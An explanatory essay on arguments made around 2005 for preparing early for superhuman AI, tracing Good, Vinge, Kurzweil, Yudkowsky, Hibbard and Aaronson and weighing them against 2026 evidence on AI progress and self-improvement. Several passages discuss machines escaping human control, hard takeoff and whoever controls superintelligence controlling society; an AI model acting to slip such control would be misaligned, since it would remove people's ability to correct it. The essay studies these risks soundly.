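# Preparing Early for the Singularity: The Case Made Around 2005 and What Came of It

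## What did people in 2005 mean by the Singularity?

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a period of very rapid change that greater-than-human intelligence would cause. Mathematicians discussed the idea from the 1950s, science-fiction writers took it up later, and by 2005 it had its own conferences and a widely read book. Around that time, a few writers and researchers argued that society should start preparing for machines more intelligent than people, although nobody knew how to build such machines and most forecasts put them decades away.

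People in 2005 meant different things by the Singularity. Some meant a runaway process in which machines design better machines. Others meant a date beyond which people cannot predict anything useful about the future. The best-known author on the subject at the time meant the steep part of an exponential curve that had long been rising.

### The intelligence explosion

The idea of a runaway process goes back to Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any engineer could, that machine could design a better one still, and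 so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. In an earlier paper, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more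 economical one. On this view, the range from the average person to the genius is narrow, and machines would cross it soon after reaching it.

Good's argument does not justify his word "unquestionably", because a machine could improve on itself without the improvements adding up to an explosion. If each new generation gains half as much as the one before it, the gains run 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 2. An explosion needs gains that come quickly and do not shrink in this way. Good did consider in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and judged it only "odds on" that there was none. Later writers have tried to identify where the feedback would come from. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, distinguishes between AI that improves software, AI that improves chip technology and AI that improves chip production, and notes that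 the software loop has the shortest delays because nobody has to build a factory.

Good himself had mixed feelings about ultraintelligent machines. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of one. A few pages later he valued such a machine at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, which one estimate put at £100,000 million or more. He added that it was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant. In his most famous sentence, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

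Most people now call Good's machine a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) and kept updating it through the 2000s. The paper compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware, and made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

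### A wall across the future

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, did most to attach the word "Singularity" to these ideas. He had used it in print since 1983. The text that later authors quote is a talk that he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, held that technology was about to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and listed four ways in which it might happen:

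- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as such an entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Only the first of these is AI in the ordinary sense. Much of the essay is about intelligence amplification, which means using computers or biology to raise human mental ability, rather than building separate intelligent machines. Vinge thought amplification was very likely the easier approach.

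Vinge took the idea of runaway machine intelligence from Good, whom he quoted at length, but complained that Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also added a claim about how far ahead people can foresee. He reported that more and more science-fiction writers, who make their living by extrapolating, felt "an opaque wall across the future". Their most careful extrapolations led, a few decades out, to something they could not imagine.

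Such a wall would require a different kind of mind, not just a faster one. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different order. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years. If the new minds are as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, people can guess what they will do about as well as a dog can guess its owner's job. Vinge considered this superhumanity the essence of the Singularity. The physicist and mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity", but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, only faster.

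Vinge also expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the estimate on computer hardware. He described a 1992 workshop where most participants thought machines would match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons did far more computing than people generally supposed, which could mean that the machines of the day were ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and the Singularity might never come.

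### Kurzweil's curve

In 2005 the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil published the book that brought the word to a general audience. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil Library, 2005), defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its effects so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. The definition mentions no superhuman machine. Such machines come into the story, and Kurzweil expected them to redesign themselves in ever faster cycles much as Good had described, but for him they continue an acceleration that began with the first living cells. (He used Good's passage as an epigraph, and ended the quotation just before the condition about docility.)

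Kurzweil illustrated the word "singularity" with the function *y* = 1/*x*, which passes every finite bound as *x* approaches zero and has no value at zero. His own forecasts, however, are mostly exponentials. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty, but it never becomes infinite. Kurzweil acknowledged this, writing that growth rates would stay finite and would only look vertical to people who had not enhanced their own minds. His Singularity is therefore relative to the observer, and occurs when unenhanced humans can no longer keep up.

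Kurzweil expected most people to merge with their technology. Microscopic robots in the bloodstream and brain would extend human thought until most of it was nonbiological. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would make this possible, with "robotics" including human-level AI. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had written with alarm about the same three technologies in 2000. Kurzweil regarded Joy as one of the few people who took exponential change as seriously as he did, though the two disagreed about what it meant.

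People often confuse Kurzweil's date for human-level machine intelligence with his date for the Singularity. In a set of questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected the hardware and software for human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s. In the book itself, he expected computers to pass the Turing test by then, conversing in a way that nobody could tell from a human being. He called this stage "just the precursor" and set the Singularity at 2045, when he expected the nonbiological intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The earlier date came from an estimate that a functional equivalent of the brain needs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Supercomputers of the time managed 10¹⁴, and he expected them to reach 10¹⁶ around 2010. He expected the software to come from brain scanning, with working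 models of every brain region by the mid-2020s.

### Where the three ideas part

Eliezer Yudkowsky was the first to sort these meanings clearly. He was a self-taught AI theorist who had helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, and he focused on "Friendly AI", a very capable AI whose goals stay beneficial to humans. In a 2007 essay on the blog of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), he divided the discussion into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, pairs them with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. Yudkowsky's own work belongs to the third school, as does that of Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who disagreed with him over how to make very capable AI safe.

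The texts don't divide as neatly as this pairing of writers and ideas suggests. Vinge's essay includes Good's intelligence explosion as well as the limit on prediction, and Kurzweil used the event horizon of a black hole as an image for his own view. The three ideas are compatible in mild form but conflict in strong form. Someone who believes that nothing can be known about what lies beyond the Singularity cannot also accept Kurzweil's descriptions of medicine and manufacturing in the 2030s and 2040s. Kurzweil argued in reply that physicists draw sound conclusions about the inside of black holes without having visited one. A sudden intelligence explosion would also break the smooth curves from which Kurzweil derived his dates.

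Because the authors meant different things, their forecasts refer to different events.

| Text | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines, with an explosion in science | 1978, as a guess |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not by the end of the twentieth century |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any route | Between 2005 and 2030 |
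| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level machine intelligence | By the end of the 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 |

Good's dates had passed by 2005. The other dates are closer together than they look, because most of the gap between 2030 and 2045 comes from different definitions of the Singularity. Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to rise quickly past the human level once it had arrived, so on his timetable the event Vinge called the Singularity would come in about 2030 or soon after, at the edge of Vinge's range.

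### Soft and hard takeoff

In a September talk at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) distinguished soft and hard takeoffs by how long the transition would last. In a soft takeoff it takes years, and people may disagree afterwards about exactly when it started and ended. In a hard takeoff it takes a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and has no obvious precursors. Vinge placed Kurzweil's book and the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec under soft takeoff, and gave Greg Bear's novel *Blood Music* as an example of a hard one.

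He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but very few about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake. A hard takeoff might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup, or as the climax of an arms race. He thought there were reasons to consider one plausible and perhaps likely. In his 1993 essay, he had already written of change "in the blink of an eye".

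In the talk, Vinge called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely *non-catastrophic* scenario on the horizon. That is a weaker claim than calling it likely, because it sets aside every future in which war or some other disaster intervenes. He also described how the Singularity might not happen even without a disaster. The best achievable software might improve only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Doubling that power every year or two would then improve software by only the same small step each time, with no runaway improvement. The symptoms would be failures of large software projects and demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

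### What AI could do in 2005

Computers in 2005 showed little sign of any takeoff, hard or soft. One had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kurzweil counted hundreds of uses of "narrow AI", by which he meant software that equals or exceeds human intelligence at a specific task. He said such programs routed e-mails and telephone calls, read electrocardiograms, flew and landed aircraft, guided weapons and made investment decisions for over a trillion dollars of funds. He was arguing a case, and his list probably overstates how much these programs did on their own. Even on his account, each did only one job, and none could hold a conversation that would pass for human. People remained far better at recognising patterns, and Kurzweil thought engineers would have to learn how the brain does it before machines could catch up. In 2005 researchers had models of a couple of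 dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and IBM was starting to simulate about 10,000 of its neurons. The field's reputation had also suffered when a commercial boom in the 1980s ended in a bust known as the "AI winter", and Kurzweil's interviewer put it to him that AI had failed to live up to expectations.

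## Why start decades before the technology exists?

Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Hibbard and Vinge gave four reasons to prepare early, even though computers in 2005 could not hold a conversation and AI had disappointed people before. First, fast progress can look negligible until shortly before it is complete. Second, experts take years to train. Third, the change might come too quickly for public debate. Fourth, people discuss a technology more calmly before fortunes depend on it. The reasons rest on different assumptions, so a flaw in one does not necessarily undermine the others.

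### Doubling looks slow until near the end

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil contrasted an "intuitive linear view" of the future, in which change continues at its present pace, with a "historical exponential view", in which the pace keeps rising. He added that an exponential trend is so flat in its early stages that it looks like no trend at all. Earlier generations therefore expected the future to resemble the present, and they were mostly right.

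These two views justify an early start only if three premises hold. First, the technology that matters must improve by a roughly constant factor each year. Second, people must judge how far off it is by assuming the present pace will continue. Third, preparing for it must take longer than the few years that remain once everyone can see it coming. Kurzweil argued for the first two. The third concerns laws, research and training, so graphs of computer power cannot establish it.

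In a July 2005 lecture, published as *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (2006), Kurzweil gave an example of linear thinking. A Nobel Prize-winning biologist had told him that self-replicating technology was a hundred years away, because researchers had solved about 1% of the problem in the past year. Kurzweil accepted the 1% figure but not the hundred years. If each year's output is double the last, the next six years add 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64%, which total more than 100%.

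He thought the Human Genome Project, a 15-year effort begun in 1990 to read the three billion letters of human DNA, had followed this pattern. He told the story in the July lecture and that November in *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* (2005), a talk to the Council on Foreign Relations. By 1989 researchers had read about one ten-thousandth of the genome, and critics said the rest would take a century or more. Ten years into the project the laboratories had finished only 2%, and the critics felt vindicated. The project still ended on time, because it takes about seven doublings to get from 1% to 100%. The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed* repeated the figure of 2% after ten years.

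If a fraction *f* of a job is complete and the completed amount doubles every *T* years, the time left is *T* × log₂(1/*f*). With 2% complete after ten years and one doubling a year, that is log₂(50), or about 5.6 years. A linear forecast from the average pace of those ten years, 0.2% a year, gives 490 years. A linear forecast from the latest year's pace still gives 98 years, because on a doubling curve the latest year contributes half of the progress so far, which here is 1% of the job.

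The arithmetic is right, but the 2% is wrong. In May 2000, ten years into the project, the Sanger Institute's *Public consortium launches final phase of human genome sequencing* (2000) gave the assembled share as 85%. In June, President Bill Clinton announced a working draft of the whole genome, as Ganguly (2020) recounts in *NHGRI commemorates 20th anniversary of White House event announcing draft human genome*. A working draft has gaps and ambiguities that laboratories must still clear up, so Kurzweil may have meant finished sequence only. Even by that measure, 2% is too low, because Collins (1999), writing for the consortium in *The Sequence of the Human Genome*, reported about 429 million finished letters, or 14% of the total, in September 1999.

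Kurzweil's doubling curve fits the record much better than his anecdote does. The curve in the table starts at his figure of one ten-thousandth in 1989.

| Date | The project's record | One doubling a year from 0.01% in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | About 6% | 5% |
| September 1999 | 14% finished, 27% with the working draft | 10% |
| May 2000 | 85% assembled | 20% |
| April 2003 | Complete | Complete |

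The 1998 figure comes from the five-year plan of the US National Human Genome Research Institute, NHGRI (1998), and the completion date comes from NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Timeline*. The amount of finished sequence doubled about four times in the four and a half years between those dates. But the match is based on very few data points and on a round starting number that Kurzweil attributed to critics.

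The growth was also less smooth than he said. The working draft went from 10% of the genome to 90% in 15 months, according to *The Human Genome Sequence Expedition*, or one doubling in less than five months. The years before had gone largely into other work, including mapping the genome. *The Human Genome Project*, an account from the mid-1990s, describes researchers meeting or exceeding most of their early goals, some ahead of time and all under budget. NHGRI's *1999*, a page of its online history, dates the start of full-scale sequencing to March of that year. The percentage was therefore low in the mid-1990s because the main work had not begun.

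The people involved attributed the later speed to particular causes. Collins listed new sequencing machines, automation and better organisation of large-scale work. Bob Waterston, who ran one of the largest sequencing centres, added competition. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reports that he showed an audience a photograph of a scowling Craig Venter, whose company Celera had announced that it would sequence the genome too. The project's managers did not expect linear progress, either. In 1998, with 6% complete, they brought the finishing date forward by two years, to 2003, and said that the laboratories would have to expand their capacity two to three times. They met this goal, which they had called "audacious".

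The genome project suggests that the share of a job already complete is a poor guide to the time left, but it does not show that progress keeps to a schedule whatever people do. Genome researchers knew the total size of their task, three billion letters, while nobody in 2005 could say whether AI researchers had done 2% of their work or a millionth.

Kurzweil estimated that the supercomputers of 2005 had reached 1% of the brain's computing capacity. He accepted that having the hardware didn't guarantee having the software, but he expected engineers to find the software by copying the brain, whose design he thought was simpler than it looked. He estimated that the genome, once compressed, contains only 30 to 100 million bytes of information. The cerebellum, which has more than half of the brain's neurons, repeats one wiring pattern of four cell types about ten billion times, with some randomness.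 A few thousand bytes of genetic information would be enough to describe this wiring.

Researchers closer to the work were less hopeful. One, who was modelling a nerve cell, told Kurzweil that a single ion channel (a pore through which the cell passes electrical signals) would take him 18 months. Adding up the remaining channels and branches, he estimated a century for the whole brain. Kurzweil replied that the work would speed up. But his evidence was mostly about the resolution of brain scanners and the cost of computing, and understanding need not grow in proportion to data. Two months after Kurzweil's lecture, Vinge raised a similar doubt, suggesting that software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power.

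Chess was Kurzweil's best AI example. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes his point that Kasparov scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Software doesn't have to improve exponentially for this to happen. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount of playing strength, a program that gains that amount every year will still pass any fixed human level, and most people will notice only when it does. But chess is one game, and in 2005 no comparable measure existed for AI in general.

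METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives tasks to both skilled people and AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. That is almost six doublings in 29 months. METR found a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole series, which begins in 2019, and 89 days since 2024.

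These numbers have several weaknesses. A model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon. Most of METR's tasks are software work with a clear test of success, which suits AI better than most jobs do. In March 2026 METR corrected its method and lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks give no reliable measurements beyond that length. Longer tasks are slow and expensive to make, because somebody has to spend days or weeks doing each one for comparison.

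Even so, the record since 2019 looks like the situation Kurzweil described. A system that could manage three and a half minutes of work in early 2023 was easy to dismiss as a toy, but it was only about eight doublings from two eight-hour days of work. Nobody could have seen this trend in 2005, though. Extrapolating METR's slower doubling time back from GPT-4 to March 2005 gives a time horizon of less than 20 billionths of a second, which is meaningless. Kurzweil's first premise had decades of data behind it for hardware but was a guess for AI software. Engineers made progress there by training programs on large amounts of data rather than by copying the brain region by region.

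### Training can take longer than the warning

The best support for the premise that preparation takes many years came from Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky appealed to a "ten-year rule" from research on expertise. Under this rule, nobody in fields from mathematics to music and tennis reaches outstanding performance without at least ten years of effort. Mozart began composing symphonies as a small child, but by Yudkowsky's account he took another 13 years to compose outstanding ones. If Friendly AI needs people this skilled, they must begin full-time training years before they are urgently needed.

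They would also have had to train themselves. Yudkowsky thought the necessary knowledge was scattered across decision theory, probability theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and several other fields, and that no curriculum brought it together. He wrote that, as of January 2006, he could find no major works to cite on the global catastrophic risks of AI.

The ten-year rule and the doubling curve together make a much stronger case for starting early than either does alone. If the world takes AI seriously once it reaches 1% of the human level, and AI's level doubles every year, human-level AI is then log₂(100), or about 6.6, years away. Students who start training at that point will still be about three years short of their ten when it arrives. For them to finish in time, the world would have to take AI seriously at about 1/1,000 of the human level, when hardly anyone would see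 a reason to. If they then need five years to do the research, the training would have to start at about 1/33,000.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If progress doubles every two years, a warning at 1% leaves more than 13 years, and the same students finish before the time runs out. If it doubles every four months, which several readings of METR's data in 2026 suggest for AI software, the warning leaves a little over two years. The 1% is only an illustration, since AI has no agreed total to take a percentage of.

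Yudkowsky thought that money could not easily make up for a late start. If the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation suddenly offered a hundred million dollars for work on Friendly AI, he expected a thousand scientists to rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant. He did not think they would be genuinely interested, since they had shown no curiosity before there was money on offer. He argued that too much money for a problem that a field is not ready to solve would be "more likely to produce anti-science than science". He did want more funding, but as multi-year grants for young scientists who had come to the subject on their own.

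Yudkowsky's inference about motives is harsh. A scientist with students to pay may be fascinated by a problem but unable to work on it without a grant. Money also changes who enters a field. Even if the first recipients relabel old projects, their doctoral students may take the new subject seriously. His argument is strongest as a point about speed, because those students would also need the ten years.

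The genome project supports his argument. It expanded suddenly in 1998 and 1999 and produced results within two years. By then it already had maps, pilot projects, trained staff, and a definition of the finished product that included the permitted error rate of one letter in 10,000. Friendly AI had none of these in 2006, so an expansion of the same size would have had no existing work to build on.

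A more serious difficulty is that the ten-year rule describes people at the top of established fields. A violinist or a mathematician practises to known standards and gets corrected along the way. A student of Friendly AI in 2006 had no machine to experiment on and few people able to tell good work from bad. Ten years of effort in those conditions might produce expertise in the wrong thing. The rule also doesn't account for useful work that falls short of genius, or for the relevant training that someone from a neighbouring field, such as a good statistician or computer scientist, already has.

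Yudkowsky acknowledged the broader objection that researchers understood too little to make any progress yet, calling it "worth worrying about". He answered that being unprepared for a problem does not remove the need to solve it, and asked how long the objectors had studied before deciding what science did not know. His reply shows that the training would be valuable if researchers could get it, but not whether they could get it in 2006.

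### The transition might outrun public debate

Hibbard worried more about how much time citizens and voters would have than about how much researchers would have. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, July 2005), he called intelligence the ultimate source of power in the world, so whoever controls machines far more intelligent than people could come to control society. He trusted democracies to handle such questions when the public cares about them, but thought that lobbying by special interests usually decides them when it does not. Teaching the public about an unfamiliar technology takes time, so the outcome depends on how much time there is.

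Hibbard asked how much time would pass between intelligent machines first having a public impact and the intelligence explosion, a question he credited the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with raising. If that time is very short, those who control the machines may control the world before an informed public can settle on a policy. Hibbard concluded that people should start building a public movement for regulation immediately.

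Hibbard saw some reason for hope about the interval, because unforeseen problems often delay complex technologies and intelligent behaviour takes time to learn. In his theory, a mind is a set of processes that learn from reward and plan using an internal model that simulates the world. A superintelligent machine would need a very accurate model of human society, which it could acquire only through long interaction with people. He expected this to be slow and "hard to conceal", so the public would have some warning.

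Vinge's hard takeoff, with its avalanche-like onset, offers no such warning. He called it "quite possibly beyond any rational planning by ourselves". But Hibbard's interval runs from the first public impact to the start of the explosion, while the length of Vinge's takeoff is the time the explosion itself takes. A hard takeoff could therefore follow many years of visible progress, and people could use those years for debate even if they could not use the final 100 hours.

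Early preparation might help even if the transition is sudden, because research and safeguards can be in place before it begins. Villages under a steep slope can likewise build barriers and move houses before any snow falls, without knowing when an avalanche will come. This helps answer the objection that early preparation matters only for transitions of intermediate speed, because society can respond to a slow one as it happens and planning for a sudden one may be useless. The objection does limit what is worth preparing. Plans that need a government to deliberate during the event are of no use in a sudden transition, or hard takeoff. Vinge preferred to aim for a soft takeoff and hoped that intelligence amplification would let people keep up.

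The interval turned out not to be very short. Chatbots reached a mass public at the end of 2022, and in late 2026, almost four years later, society was still arguing about what to do with them. Hibbard was right that the public would get some warning, but partly wrong about why. He expected machines to learn about human society through years of conspicuous contact with it. Language models instead learned mainly from an enormous amount of text that people had already written, inside data centres where the public could not watch, and the public got its warning because companies sold the results.

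Whether an intelligence explosion has begun depends on whether AI is speeding up AI research, and people disagree about that. Anthropic stated in *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September it reported that Claude, supervised by people, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI claimed in *Research Acceleration* (September 2026) to have an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people setting the priorities. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

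These are companies' claims about their own products, and Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. They also measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did its part instantly. The other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would run at about 1.35 times its old speed (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger if cheap machine labour allows studies that nobody would otherwise have tried, or smaller if people spend the time they save on checking.

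Evidence from outside the companies is less encouraging. MIT Sloan's *AI Boosts Worker Productivity — But Does That Translate to Final Outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which AI raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. In *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both pieces of work. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that the agents still had little judgement about what counts as a good result.

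If AI were already making AI research much faster, AI systems should be improving at a rising rate. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, the score rose by about 16 points a year, only slightly faster. The index could miss an acceleration that has only just begun, because research done in August will not reach a product until later. On this evidence, AI helps with a growing part of the work of building AI, but nobody has shown that each improvement speeds up the next, as Good's argument requires. The evidence does not rule out a hard takeoff, since a fast transition might also begin from the present state.

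### Calm debate comes with ignorance

Hibbard ended his essay by calling his own time "a thoughtful and relaxed setting" for discussing the ethics of machines. He expected the subject to dominate politics later in the century, "with much sound and fury", and hoped that ideas developed early would lay the groundwork for sensible policies. His argument assumes that people reason better about a technology before they fear it or have money or power at stake, and that early ideas will last until the political debate begins.

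The first assumption is plausible, and Hibbard could already point to interests that were forming. He thought the largest investments in AI came from people who wanted an advantage in financial markets and people who wanted machines to replace soldiers. The US military's Future Combat Systems project, which was to automate and network the battlefield, was estimated to cost $127 billion. He called these motives "relatively innocent" for the time being, and thought the real danger would come when such efforts produced machines much more intelligent than people.

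But the discussion was calm because almost nobody was taking part. By Hibbard's account, special interests usually decide the questions that the public ignores, so a calm discussion among a few enthusiasts has little influence on the result. His example of how hard it was to bring the subject into serious politics was the US Social Security system, which plans its pensions with 75-year projections. In 2005 its trustees assumed that productivity growth would fall to 1.6% a year by 2013 and stay there until 2079. Machines able to do every job would invalidate that assumption, yet machine intelligence had not come up in the pension debate. Hibbard suspected that politicians had either not heard of the idea or feared ridicule for raising it. Kurzweil made the same complaint in his July lecture, noting that people in the debate were looking ahead to 2042, close to his date for the Singularity,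 and still assuming growth of 1.7% a year.

The early debate was free of vested interests, but fear of ridicule also inhibited researchers. Yudkowsky wrote that after the AI field's embarrassments, it took daring just to discuss human-level machines in public, and that people who went that far tended to go no further. Discussing superhuman AI took more daring, and discussing precautions against it took more still.

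David Collingridge had described the general problem 25 years earlier, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change its course easily, but they do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, industries, jobs and habits have developed around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which considered the dust that cars raised from untarred roads to be their most serious problem. Dust was a nuisance the commission could recommend action on, but no one could yet confidently predict the more important consequences of cars.

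Half of the dilemma supports Hibbard, because it explains why a quiet period is worth using. The other half explains the risk of using it, which is that people who write rules for superintelligent machines decades in advance may regulate the wrong thing. Hibbard's essay assumed a machine that learns from reward and learns about people by living among them, and a law based on that picture would have fitted the language models of the 2020s badly. Early rules can also do harm, because they create vested interests and officials who have to defend the rules.

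Since people will make mistakes about a young technology, Collingridge advised them to prefer decisions they can easily correct and to watch for signs of error, rather than to wait. By that standard, training researchers and building ways to measure AI's progress are good early steps, unlike writing a detailed code for machines that nobody has built, because they remain largely useful even if the forecasts turn out wrong. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies Hibbard's reasoning to the present and proposes that governments set up institutions now, before power becomes concentrated in ways that are hard to reverse. It suggests, among other things, spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across several democratic countries. Unlike Hibbard in 2005, its readers can see which companies and countries own the chips, and those owners already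 have a great deal to lose.

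## Was 2005 too early to do anything useful?

People can accept every reason for preparing early and still think 2005 was too soon. Decades of warning help only if there is something useful to do with them, and in 2005 nobody had a machine to test, a theory of how one would work, or a reliable date for its arrival. Some critics who favoured waiting accepted that superintelligence might be possible but thought researchers knew too little to say anything worthwhile about it. Others thought the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

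### Aaronson's reasons for working on something else

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who works mainly on quantum computing, read Kurzweil's book in 2008 and answered it on his blog in *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008). He shared Kurzweil's wish to end disease and death, and saw nothing wrong with using technology to do it. But he was not convinced that the Singularity would come by 2045, or even by 2300. He wrote that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take "many more centuries or millennia".

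Aaronson left the subject alone mainly because he thought somebody would have to answer a great many easier questions before human-level AI, and this reason did not depend on dates. Theoretical computer scientists are used to problems that they can state clearly but have no idea how to solve. The best known is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Aaronson did not spend his life on that problem either, because he had learned to look for an easier question that had to come first.

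He also thought that distant goals often turn out to be the wrong ones. While working toward uploading human minds into computers, for example, scientists might learn something about biology or physics that makes the plan look foolish. He could not say what that would be, but he thought the lack of a known objection counts for less the further ahead people look.

Aaronson also appealed to the division of labour. He saw "relatively little worth saying about the Singularity", given how little anyone knew, and thought that other people were already saying it well. He didn't object to a few people devoting their lives to it, just as a few should perhaps worry about asteroids. Because those few were working on it, everyone else had less need to. His argument was about how many people should work on the Singularity, so it is compatible with a small group starting early.

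Another of Aaronson's reasons, the Doomsday Argument, hardly supports waiting. In this argument, each person is a random draw from everyone who will ever live. A random person is unlikely to be among the very first humans, so the people still to come probably don't outnumber those so far by an enormous factor. Aaronson used the argument only to temper optimism about the future, but anyone who suspects that history may end soon has more reason to study what could end it. In a comment under the post, Michael Vassar argued that the Doomsday Argument should make Aaronson more willing to believe in advanced nanotechnology and biotechnology, because they might enable small groups to cause human extinction.

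Aaronson's forecast came partly from his own experience of AI. At twelve he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, but got stuck on the part that had to understand the question. At Cornell he programmed football-playing robots and learned a lot about passing a ball, but little about intelligence. He concluded that AI was making exciting progress but was still nowhere near its ultimate goal. He saw no contradiction between the two, and the history of science supports him.

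Yudkowsky replied in the comments to *The Singularity Is Far* that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far away. He argued that a problem feels very hard to anyone who doesn't know the solution, however soon it will be solved. He said powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible five years before they were achieved, just as they had a century before.

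If Yudkowsky was right, nobody could confidently date the arrival of AI, near or far, and he accepted that this applied to Kurzweil too. Later evidence supports him. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found that forecasts of AI's arrival were widely scattered and showed no sign of converging, and that experts' forecasts looked much like non-experts'. Given that record, it is sensible to spread the probability over many decades, which means neither ruling out an early arrival nor planning on one.

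### What Aaronson did next

In June 2022, fourteen years after the blog post, Aaronson announced that he would take a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI!*, he described the job as thinking about the theoretical foundations of AI safety, including what his own field, computational complexity, could contribute to getting an AI to do what people want. He added that he didn't know the answer. The leave grew to two years, and he became part of the company's Superalignment team. In May 2024, he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that OpenAI was splitting up the team after its two leaders resigned. He would spend his last months there on work such as watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text so that others can detect where it came from.

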